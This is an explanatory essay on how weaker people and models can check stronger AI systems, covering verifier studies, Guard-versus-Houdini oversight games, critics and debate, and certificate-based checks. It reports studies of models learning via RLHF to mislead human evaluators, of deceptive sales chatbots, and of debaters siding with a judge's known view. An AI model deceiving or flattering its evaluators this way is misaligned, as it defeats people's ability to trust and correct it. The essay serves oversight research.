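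Outside mathematics, strong checkers sometimes make the opposite error, rejecting good work. People will soon switch off a checker that rejects half of everything. In *VerifierBench* (2026), nineteen models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad work but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of good work. Even the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, was far from reliable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol became stricter when given the policy document that applied to the agent's work, but no better at telling good work from bad.

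### How many errors get through

If a stronger author makes fewer errors but a checker misses more of them, the user might end up better or worse off. Let e be the author's error rate, D the checker's error detection rate and A the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Out of all the answers, a share e(1 − D) is wrong and gets accepted, and a share (1 − e)A is right and gets accepted. So

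P(wrong given accepted) = e(1 − D) / [e(1 − D) + (1 − e)A].

In an invented example, the checker accepts 90% of right answers (A = 0.9). A weak author is wrong 30% of the time, and the checker catches 80% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 63 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 8.7% of accepted answers are wrong (6/69). A strong author is wrong 10% of the time, but the checker catches only 40% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 81 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 6.9% of accepted answers are wrong (6/87).

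The strong author makes a third as many errors as the weak one, but the user ends up with six wrong answers with either author. The user does get 18 more right answers from the strong author. The checker's objections also become less informative. Of the 31 answers it rejects from the weak author, 24 are wrong, compared with only 4 of the 13 it rejects from the strong author. After looking into a few of the strong author's rejected answers, the user may reasonably conclude that the checker is a nuisance.

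However, a checker can't let through more errors than the author makes, so once the strong author's error rate falls below 6%, the rate reaching the user is also below 6%, even if nobody checks. For honest mistakes, then, the drop in errors made can more than offset the drop in the share caught, and a person who checks badly may still do best to ask the strongest model available.

This doesn't carry over to deception, because a better model doesn't make a fraudster deceive people less often. Suppose half of the offers someone receives are dishonest. If her checker catches 80% of the dishonest offers and accepts 90% of the honest ones, 18% of the offers she accepts are dishonest. If the dishonest offers become better written and the checker catches only 40% of them, the dishonest share of the offers she accepts rises to 40%.

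The formula also helps people choose between checkers. If 30% of a batch of proofs were wrong, then at the rates Kong and colleagues measured, 12.7% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be wrong, compared with 21.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5 would also reject about 15 valid proofs in every hundred, compared with two or three for Claude Opus 4.8. A patient checking a dose would presumably want the stricter checker, while somebody sorting through restaurant suggestions would not.

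A person who can't afford a strong check on every answer can still use one on some of them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose which. In the paper, a weak checker gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of answers scoring 0.8 are right, for example, the best policy uses two thresholds. The user accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and pays for a strong check on the rest.

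A checker whose scores are accurate for a weak model's mistakes may give high scores to a stronger model's consistent mistakes, which would then pass without reaching the strong checker. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm addresses this by also sending the strong checker a small random share of the confident verdicts and adjusting the thresholds based on the results. A shopkeeper could do the same by hand, asking an accountant to check every invoice the software flags as doubtful and one in fifty of those it passes.

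### What a gap in general strength predicts

None of these tests measures what happens when the gap becomes much wider. Engels and colleagues tried to predict this from their games between a Guard and a Houdini. Their formula for the chance of winning uses the difference between the two players' ratings at the game. But people usually know the difference in two models' general strength instead, which Engels and colleagues measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

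A curve in three parts connects general strength to skill at the game. If g is a model's general rating, its rating at the game is

- E₁, when g is below a minimum g₁ and the model can't really play
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), when g lies between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, when g is above g₂ and further strength adds nothing.

The slope α is the number of game points gained for each general point. Houdinis and Guards have separate curves because hiding something and finding it are different skills.

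The same general gap can therefore mean very different things. Suppose the Houdini is 400 general points ahead and both players are on the sloping part of their curves. If a general point is worth one game point to each, and two equally strong players would have equal chances, the game gap is also 400 and the Guard wins 9% of the time. Now suppose a general point is worth only half a game point, and the Guard's task is easier by 200 points to begin with. The game gap is zero and the Guard wins half the time. If instead a general point is worth two game points and the Guard has no head start, the gap is 800 and the Guard wins about 1% of the time. (These numbers are invented, but the real games differed in just these ways.)

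In debate, for example, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did hardly any better than weaker ones. Less equipped people would want their disputes to take this form. When they can choose how to check something, they should pick a method in which the other side's cleverness makes little difference, such as asking to see the original document. Negotiating by telephone is probably a bad choice.

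For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues forecast a best achievable success rate of 51.7% in debate, far above their forecasts for Mafia and the code game, and 9.4% in a fourth game. The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The models in the experiments had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two players were more than 274 points apart. All four forecasts are therefore extrapolations, which assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range.

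### Chains of checkers

Those success rates already include the help of intermediaries. Instead of having the Guard face a far stronger model directly, Engels and colleagues let it check a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next, and so on up to the target. Every check must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances of its links:

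P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

With the same 400-point gap, one game point per general point, and no head start for the Guard, a direct check succeeds 9% of the time. Adding an intermediary halfway lowers the success rate to less than 6%. Each check then spans 200 points and succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed.

If the Guard's task is easier by 400 points, a direct check succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediary there are two checks, which each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediaries there are three checks, which each succeed 82% of the time, and all three succeed 56% of the time, so one intermediary works best here. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Longer chains help when the game favours the Guard and the gap in general ability is wide, but a single direct check is best when the game favours the Houdini.

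Multiplying the chances assumes that the checks fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real checks may depend on one another, so their errors could compound or partly cancel out.

A chain is also of limited use to someone with only a weak model, because its links are stronger models that she doesn't have. A developer has all of these models and could build a chain, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. For now, users have little evidence that anyone has checked their chatbots this way.

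### When people do the checking

A model in these experiments checks every answer it receives, using only the text. A person can also call the landlord, ask a colleague or remember what happened last time, but people who use chatbots seem to skip the check often.

Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people puzzles that need no special knowledge but have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above the baseline when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Across 1,372 participants, people accepted the faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time (Orland, *"Cognitive surrender"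 leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*).

Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable. With a gain of 25 points when it is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong, consulting it helps on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. But people who trust it this way don't correct most of its errors.

Because the researchers scripted the answers, the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would have fooled more people. Another study suggests that a model needn't be strong to fool people. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment with Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers picked because it was usually wrong on their questions. People using the model answered 9% of the questions correctly, against 27% for people without AI, and only 3% admitted that they didn't know, against 44%.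 Paying participants for accuracy raised their score to just 16%.

The effect that Zhou and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller in people who read an answer without help. If they already miss most of a weak model's errors, the share they miss can't rise much with a stronger model. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a weak model can produce. A person who is skimming may also miss the self-contradictions that help an AI checker catch a weak model's errors.

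An older experiment came closer to varying the model that wrote the answers while people checked them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after training that rewarded it for answers people approved of. People judged its answers to reading questions and the computer programs it wrote. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong work, using only cases that both versions had got wrong. The training did more to win people's approval than to make the work correct. This suggests that people have some ability to detect errors, and that a model can learn to get around it.

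A person's habits can matter more than the strength of her tools. In another invented example, one user has a checker that catches 80% of errors, but she runs it on only a quarter of answers and believes its warnings three quarters of the time. She stops 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 15%, of the errors. Her neighbour's checker catches only 40%, but he runs it on every answer and believes it equally often, so he stops 30%. Games between models leave out both the decision to check and the decision to believe the result, so they fit best where software checks automatically, as in a spam filter, and worst where someone reads an answer on her phone without checking it.

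Experts do better, but only when they have time to check carefully. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) is a mathematician's account of working with AI on error bounds. In one case, the model started from the assumption that a derivative never changes sign, then treated it as constant without stating this. The result looked perfect and the argument seemed convincing at first. Only a detailed check exposed the error.

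Even the company with the stronger model can miss its errors. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company's researchers thought the model's proof of the second problem was probably correct until they read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Scientific American described most of the AI proofs submitted to the challenge as "very convincing nonsense", and experts began to question some of the credible-looking ones almost as soon as the official answers came out. The people who set the problems could find the faults without a better model than OpenAI's because they had worked out the proofs themselves.

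## What an AI critic or an opposing adviser adds

People who ask an AI about a lease or a medicine rarely know the right answer beforehand, unlike the mathematicians who set the First Proof problems. An AI critic can partly make up for this by highlighting likely problems, since checking one suspicious clause takes far less effort than checking a whole lease.

A model writes an answer, a critic objects to something or reports no fault, and a judge gives the verdict. The critic can fail by missing a real fault or by inventing one. A judge who looks into an invented fault can dismiss it after losing only some time. A missed fault is harder to recover from, because the judge gets no hint of where to look and may take the critic's approval as a reason to stop looking.

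In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues showed model-written critiques to workers who were looking for flaws in answers. The workers found more flaws than they did without critiques, in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) adds that larger models improved more at critiquing summaries than at writing them.

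Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But it sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

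### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The people in those studies were paid to check code or text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead used AI models as judges, which made it possible to test judges of different strength. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

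In each of five pairings, a strong model wrote an answer and a weaker model judged it. In consultancy, the strong model then defended its answer, and the judge saw no other arguments. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic that chose whether to agree or disagree with the answer, and both copies argued their positions to the judge. No model was assigned a position, so a strong model that defended a wrong answer had normally made a mistake rather than set out to deceive the judge.

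Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by accepting everything. Out of all the answers, let R be the number of wrong ones the judge rejects, M the number of wrong ones it misses, A the number of right ones it accepts and I the number of right ones it rejects. Then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2R / (2R + M + I) + 2A / (2A + M + I)].

About 26 in 100 of the programs Qwen3.5-122B wrote were wrong. A judge that accepted every program would be right 74% of the time but score only 0.42. With consultancy, the actual judge rejected about 10 of every 26 wrong programs and scored 0.69, while with a critic it rejected 17 to 18 and scored 0.83.

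The published error counts also give each judge's error detection rate, at least approximately:

| Author and critic | Judge | Wrong answers rejected, consultancy | Wrong answers rejected, debate | Change in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 53% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 78% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 39% | 67% | +14.0 |
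| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 58% | 58% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62% | 57% | −0.2 |

The 62% is the roughest of these figures because that consultancy run covered more problems than the debate run. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the judges still accepted at least 95% of the right answers, so the critics did not just make them more likely to reject any answer.

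Elasky and colleagues think the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge has to meet a separate condition. Qwen3.5-122B scored about 0.86 at this as a critic, while its judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, or less than a point better, even though gpt-oss-120b solves 68% of the programming problems by itself and gpt-oss-20b only 59%. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a more useful critic.

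The judge still has to check what the critic says. Claude Opus read a sample of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an example. In the pairings that gained, the judges did so in at least 78% of their correct verdicts. The judge gpt-oss-20b did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only the author, but in 31% when there was also a critic. It seems to have summarised what the critic said instead of checking for itself. No person verified these labels, but the drop is too large to be explained by a few mislabelled transcripts.

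This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. Both conditions were also unmet in the same two pairings, so the results can't show what happens when a judge checks carefully but has a poor critic, or the reverse.

### Good objections and invented ones

One of the programming tasks was to build a tree, a branching diagram, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the author's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, found that the program handled them correctly, and approved it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a test that nobody had suggested, and the program failed it.

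In another case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, drew up a table that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for zero, and it ruled against the critic with 99% confidence.

The critics also made many mistakes. Based on the published counts, they missed 22% to 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and objected to 1% to 16% of the right ones. A third of the objections from Qwen3.5-35B, the smallest critic, were unfounded, compared with about 3% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Inventing a fault was much easier in code than in the grid puzzles. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that lowers a counter, and got the wrong output. When the author pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.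 A judge that can't run the program has trouble telling such a trace from a correct one.

Judges got nearly all the benefit of a debate from the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a shorter version in which the judge saw only the answer and that statement. In the three pairings that benefited, the two versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ measurably.

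A second adviser that only defends an answer does not replace a critic. In a preliminary test, two copies of the strong model each wrote and defended an answer. Compared with having a single consultant, the larger Qwen judge did about as well and the smaller one did significantly worse.

### What this means for someone with a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, a model as strong as the author and the critic:

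| | Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | Judge: Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Debate | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The critic added 14.0 points for the weaker judge but only 3.3 for the stronger one, because the stronger judge could already find most of what the critic found. The weaker judge was 11 points behind when the two heard only the author, but less than a point behind when both heard the same critic. If this carried over to ordinary life, giving a less equipped person and a better equipped one the same good critic would remove most of the difference between them.

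But part of the 14 points came from poor instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to be sceptical and to look for a concrete input that breaks the program. The smaller judge sometimes made one up, and in one case it described a bug that the line above explicitly prevented. A simpler prompt raised its consultancy score to 0.77 and left its debate score almost unchanged, which reduced the critic's contribution to 7.3 points. Better instructions are free, so a less equipped person should try those first. But it is hard to know in advance which instructions will work better, since the same prompt lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores.

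A critic no better than its user may add nothing, and it may lead the user to check less. A person who judges an answer with the help of a free model, then asks the same model for a critique, will probably gain little from the critique. A critic that seems more capable could also help less than expected, as gpt-oss-120b did. Elasky and colleagues recommend trying a critic first on a small set of cases with known answers. A small firm could give its bookkeeper thirty old invoices, some with known errors, and compare how many errors the bookkeeper catches with and without the critic.

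Elasky and colleagues did not test the case that matters most for unequal access, in which the critic is weaker than the author. Every critic in their study was a copy of the author, so the two were equally strong. A tenant who uses a free model to examine a contract drafted by a landlord's frontier model has a weaker critic. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of a stronger model's wrong answers, which suggests that such a critic would miss a lot. As Elasky and colleagues note, Saunders and colleagues had already found that larger models are better critics and also write answers that are harder to criticise, so the better equipped party gets both advantages. Theorists have designed forms of debate in which an honest side needs far less computing power than a dishonest one, but Elasky and colleagues did not test those.

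A layperson differs from a model judge, however. Someone who knows nothing about tenancy law is a poor judge of a lease, so even a modest model can easily be a better one. A critic far from the frontier can therefore meet the first of the two requirements, and the rest depends on whether the layperson looks up its claims.

### Hearing only the other side

When a customer asks a company's chatbot whether a product suits her and has no other adviser, she is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. If the company has set up the chatbot to sell, its answer may be deliberately wrong. Experiments with people imitate this by assigning the adviser an answer to argue for, which is wrong about half the time.

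*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments of this sort with 507 people. The participants first chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, while others questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Everybody then chose again.

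Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 who had a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than among those who read a debate.

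The gain from debate is less impressive because the debate group started below 50%, so flipping a coin on these two-option questions would also have improved its accuracy. The difference between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be due to chance in groups of this size. The better evidence for debate is that nearly five times as many people moved towards the truth as away from it after a debate.

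*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with more data. In the study, 68 people judged COVID-19 claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The adviser was GPT-4o, and people could question it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

That 60.0% is an average of two situations. People ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Of the people who started out right and then heard an adviser argue against them, only 49.3% were still right at the end. Some of this was ordinary wavering, since about one in ten people who started out right switched to the wrong answer even when the adviser agreed with them.

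These figures also show when a single adviser is good enough. If the adviser is right a share h of the time, and people respond to it as they did in this experiment, then

P(person ends up right) = 0.84h + 0.37(1 − h).

When h is about 0.70, this matches the 70% accuracy that people achieved with debate. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time, clearly better than with a debate, which always gives the false side equal space. With a fraudster's chatbot, they would be right 37% of the time. People might trust an adviser more or less if they knew its record. An ordinary chatbot answering ordinary questions is probably well above the break-even point, so routine debates would help its users little. An opposing adviser is worth having when the only other adviser belongs to someone who profits from the wrong answer.

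The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments partly avoids this drawback because it is allowed to agree with the author, so users see an objection only when the critic detects an apparent problem.

### People who start out wrong

Half of Rahman and colleagues' participants held sceptical views about COVID-19, for instance about vaccines or masks, and half held mainstream ones. The two groups initially judged the specific claims about equally well, with 62% and 64% accuracy, and debate raised both by about seven points. With a single adviser, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while the sceptical group's rose from 59% to 64%. For sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

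In this experiment, debate did more to protect correct beliefs than to change wrong ones that people held confidently. Among people who were confident and right, 13% gave up the right answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Among those who were confident and wrong, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though that difference could be due to chance.

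Carro and colleagues' participants had weaker opinions, and those who started with a mistaken general belief about the subject improved from 20% to 44% correct. That is still less than half, so somebody who is badly misinformed may need more than three hundred words from each side.

Debate also left people with a better idea of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

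### Three people and a vote

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining people's judgments made them more accurate. They afterwards grouped participants who had read the same debate, without consulting one another, into 72 groups of three. The majority vote in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the highest final accuracy among the human judges.

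Simple probability explains most of the majority result. If each of three people is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Across the experiments the groups came from, people were right about 59% of the time after the debate, which means a majority of three would be right 63% of the time. When people are wrong more often than right, taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer more likely. The main debate group was right 41% of the time before the debate, and at that rate the majority is right only 37% of the time. Three friends who know nothing about a subject may therefore do worse by voting than one of them would alone, unless they hear both sides first.

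Weighting answers by confidence helped because people who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Pooled across two of the experiments, 61% of all final answers were right, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Consultancy inflates confidence, so the same weighting might make a group's answer less accurate if each member had heard only a consultant.

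In another experiment, reading a debate raised the accuracy of groups of people from 52.0% to 63.0%, but talking it over for three to ten minutes did not raise it further (62.2%). Voting didn't make up for a majority that began with the wrong general belief, either. Even with weighted votes, groups with such a majority were right 44% of the time, compared with 86% for groups in which most members began with the right belief. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups from existing data, so nobody has yet observed people using such a vote to make a decision.

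### Why some model judges gained and others did not

A less equipped person might prefer to let a small model read both sides and report who is right, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, judged debates in two of these studies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, it was right 70.7% of the time after debates, about as often as people and 19 percentage points more often than after consultancies. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate did not significantly help any of the three small models tested, including Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy of another of the three, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% after it, slightly worse than guessing.

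The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Carro and colleagues compared the judge's answers before and after a debate, and tested consultancy with only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. If a judge lost ten points in a debate and thirty in a consultancy, debate would look good compared with consultancy but bad compared with the judge's answers before the debate.

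The studies also differed in how much the advisers could tell the judge. Rahman and colleagues gave their advisers reference sources to cite, so a judge could learn something new. In Carro and colleagues' study, the models had probably seen the facts in training. Several of the larger judges were right more than 84% of the time before they read anything, so reading a debate could mostly only lead them to change right answers to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Carro and colleagues favour the explanation that the judges had little to learn from the debates, and point out that model judges gained a good deal in an earlier experiment by Khan and others, in which the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge.

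The advisers' strength may also matter. Claude Opus 4.5 is much stronger than GPT-4o, the adviser in the COVID-19 study, and a small judge may be unable to follow Opus's arguments or resist the false ones. Engels and colleagues' forecast for debate at a wide gap, 51.7%, was also barely better than guessing. But debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped human judges, who presumably knew less about the subjects than any of the models did. Carro and colleagues also told many of their model judges to hold a mistaken belief and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction.

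No study changed these factors one at a time. New information is the most likely explanation, partly because a similar explanation fits Elasky and colleagues' results. Their judges could see the whole problem, but the useful critics pointed out a counterexample or an inconsistency that the judge had not worked out and could then check. A critic that quotes the relevant section of the housing law would probably help the tenant more than one that argues skillfully.

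Panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges did no better than panels of three, and making three copies agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges were a mix of models with different assigned backgrounds.

In an earlier study of moral and opinion questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which answer each of four models consistently gave. A model judge found the models more persuasive when they defended that answer than when they argued against it, which should give an honest adviser a small advantage. But when the models could choose a side and knew which way the judge leaned, they tended to choose the judge's side. When the models took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. A user who sets up a debate at home should therefore assign the sides,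 keep her own opinion to herself, and get both opening statements before showing either adviser the other's.

### Weak critics and strong models

A weak model can also help as a critic, by commenting on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on three benchmarks in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. On a test of following detailed instructions, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 raised its score from 61.6% to 72.1% after comments from a model about a quarter of its size. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems, with comments from a model that solved 40% of them on its own.

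A weak critic can help here because it doesn't have to get the answer right. A remark such as "you haven't dealt with the case where the tenant leaves early" may be enough, since the strong model can work out the rest. Users often do this when they tell a chatbot that something looks wrong.

The critic's comments may have helped less than the scores suggest. Jin and colleagues compared the strong model's revised answers with its first attempts, not with answers it revised without comments. Even when they deliberately reused a comment that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the instruction-following score was 68.3%, well above the 61.6% for first attempts. Much of the improvement on that test may therefore have come from having a second try. Helpful comments raised the score further, so the comments did matter to some extent. On the science questions, with sixteen attempts at each,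 the model did slightly worse with harmful comments than with none.

The arrangement also needs a strong model that is trying to get the answer right. A chatbot that has made an honest mistake will often correct it when a user objects, but a landlord's agent that left out the early-departure clause on purpose can use the objection to write a more convincing excuse. Jin and colleagues later trained strong models on the critiques, but they kept only the critiques that led to a correct answer, which required somebody to know the correct answer.

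### Who would supply the critic

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the critic, paid for it and showed its arguments to the judge. Outside the laboratory, someone else has to do this, and a company that sells through a chatbot has little reason to provide a critic.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for a single important document. By Elasky and colleagues' estimates, having the judge read a critic's opening statement as well as the answer added about half a cent per task with the Qwen models, 7 cents with the Gemini models and 33 cents with the Claude models. The tasks were programming problems and puzzles. A long contract would cost more, but probably not so much more that a tenant would notice. The sums are larger for a company that serves everyone. If each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying received one critique a week, the bill would be about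 $290 million a year at half a cent each and about $19 billion at 33 cents.

AI developers are the obvious suppliers of critics, since they have the strong models and can attach a critic to every answer. OpenAI has already used one to help the people who train its models write reviews. According to OpenAI, other trainers preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. A critic in a consumer product would be harder to justify commercially, because it would slow down answers and regularly show customers that the product was wrong. It might also overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, although in Elasky and colleagues' experiments a second copy of the same model still caught between 47% and 78% of the errors.

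A user can paste an answer into another company's chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. This takes a minute, costs nothing on a free plan, and should avoid some of the shared blind spots. It works less well in a live conversation, where she would need something like a warden, a second model that watches and privately warns her. A free critic is also only as good as the free models available, while the other side may have paid for a better one.

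Organisations that already take people's side, such as tenants' associations, trade unions and consumer groups, could buy stronger critics and share them among their members. They could also test a critic on old cases with known outcomes, which few individuals would bother to do. But a member would still have to bring them the document, and someone whom a chatbot has just convinced may feel too sure to seek a check, since people who heard only one adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment were unusually confident.

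## Answers that a weaker party can check

A critic can point to a suspicious clause, but the user still has to decide whether the objection is sound. For some answers, the author can supply a certificate, which lets a much weaker checker confirm the answer. In a few cases the answer itself is enough. For example, a user can confirm that two primes are the factors of a number by multiplying them on a pocket calculator.

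### Checking a product without redoing it

Suppose a powerful system outputs C as the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing C by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of its million entries, or a billion in all.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper way. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones, then tests whether

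A(Br) = Cr.

The test multiplies B by r, A by the result, and C by r. Each of these steps multiplies a matrix by a list, which takes a million multiplications. One round takes 3 million multiplications and twenty rounds take 60 million, which is 6% of the full calculation.

If C is right, the two sides always agree, apart from rounding. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero, say d in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

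d·r_j + (terms that don't involve r_j).

For any outcome of the other coin tosses, the two possible values of r_j give results that differ by d, so at most one of those results can be zero. A single round therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time. The probability that twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses all miss it is at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

This calculation doesn't depend on the author's strength. The model checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested caught fewer errors as the authors got stronger, but Freivalds' test catches a clever forgery as reliably as an honest mistake. The checker must keep the coin tosses secret until the author has committed to C, because an author who knew them could choose a wrong C that passes. The test also checks only the multiplication, so it wouldn't detect wrong inputs, such as last year's prices in A.

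### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that spells out every step of a proof so that a program called a kernel can check it using only the rules of logic, without mathematical insight. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Yet a day later, Lean users, including the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

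Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand, of a proof of the same hypothesis. The proof had no certificate. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Those readers needed good tools or a lot of expertise to check the draft, but they would have needed neither to check a certificate with a kernel.

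The computer check shows that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from Lean's standard axioms. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of how this can go wrong. According to Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

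For the Riemann hypothesis the statement takes one line, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

ζ is the zeta function, and the exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on are its "trivial" zeros. This statement also depends on the natural numbers starting at 0. If they started at 1, the exceptions would start at −4, and the zero at −2 would make the statement false.

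Readers have good reason to trust this line because Alpöge and Claude didn't write it. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement in a journal sixteen months before the proof appeared. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly matched Mathlib's.

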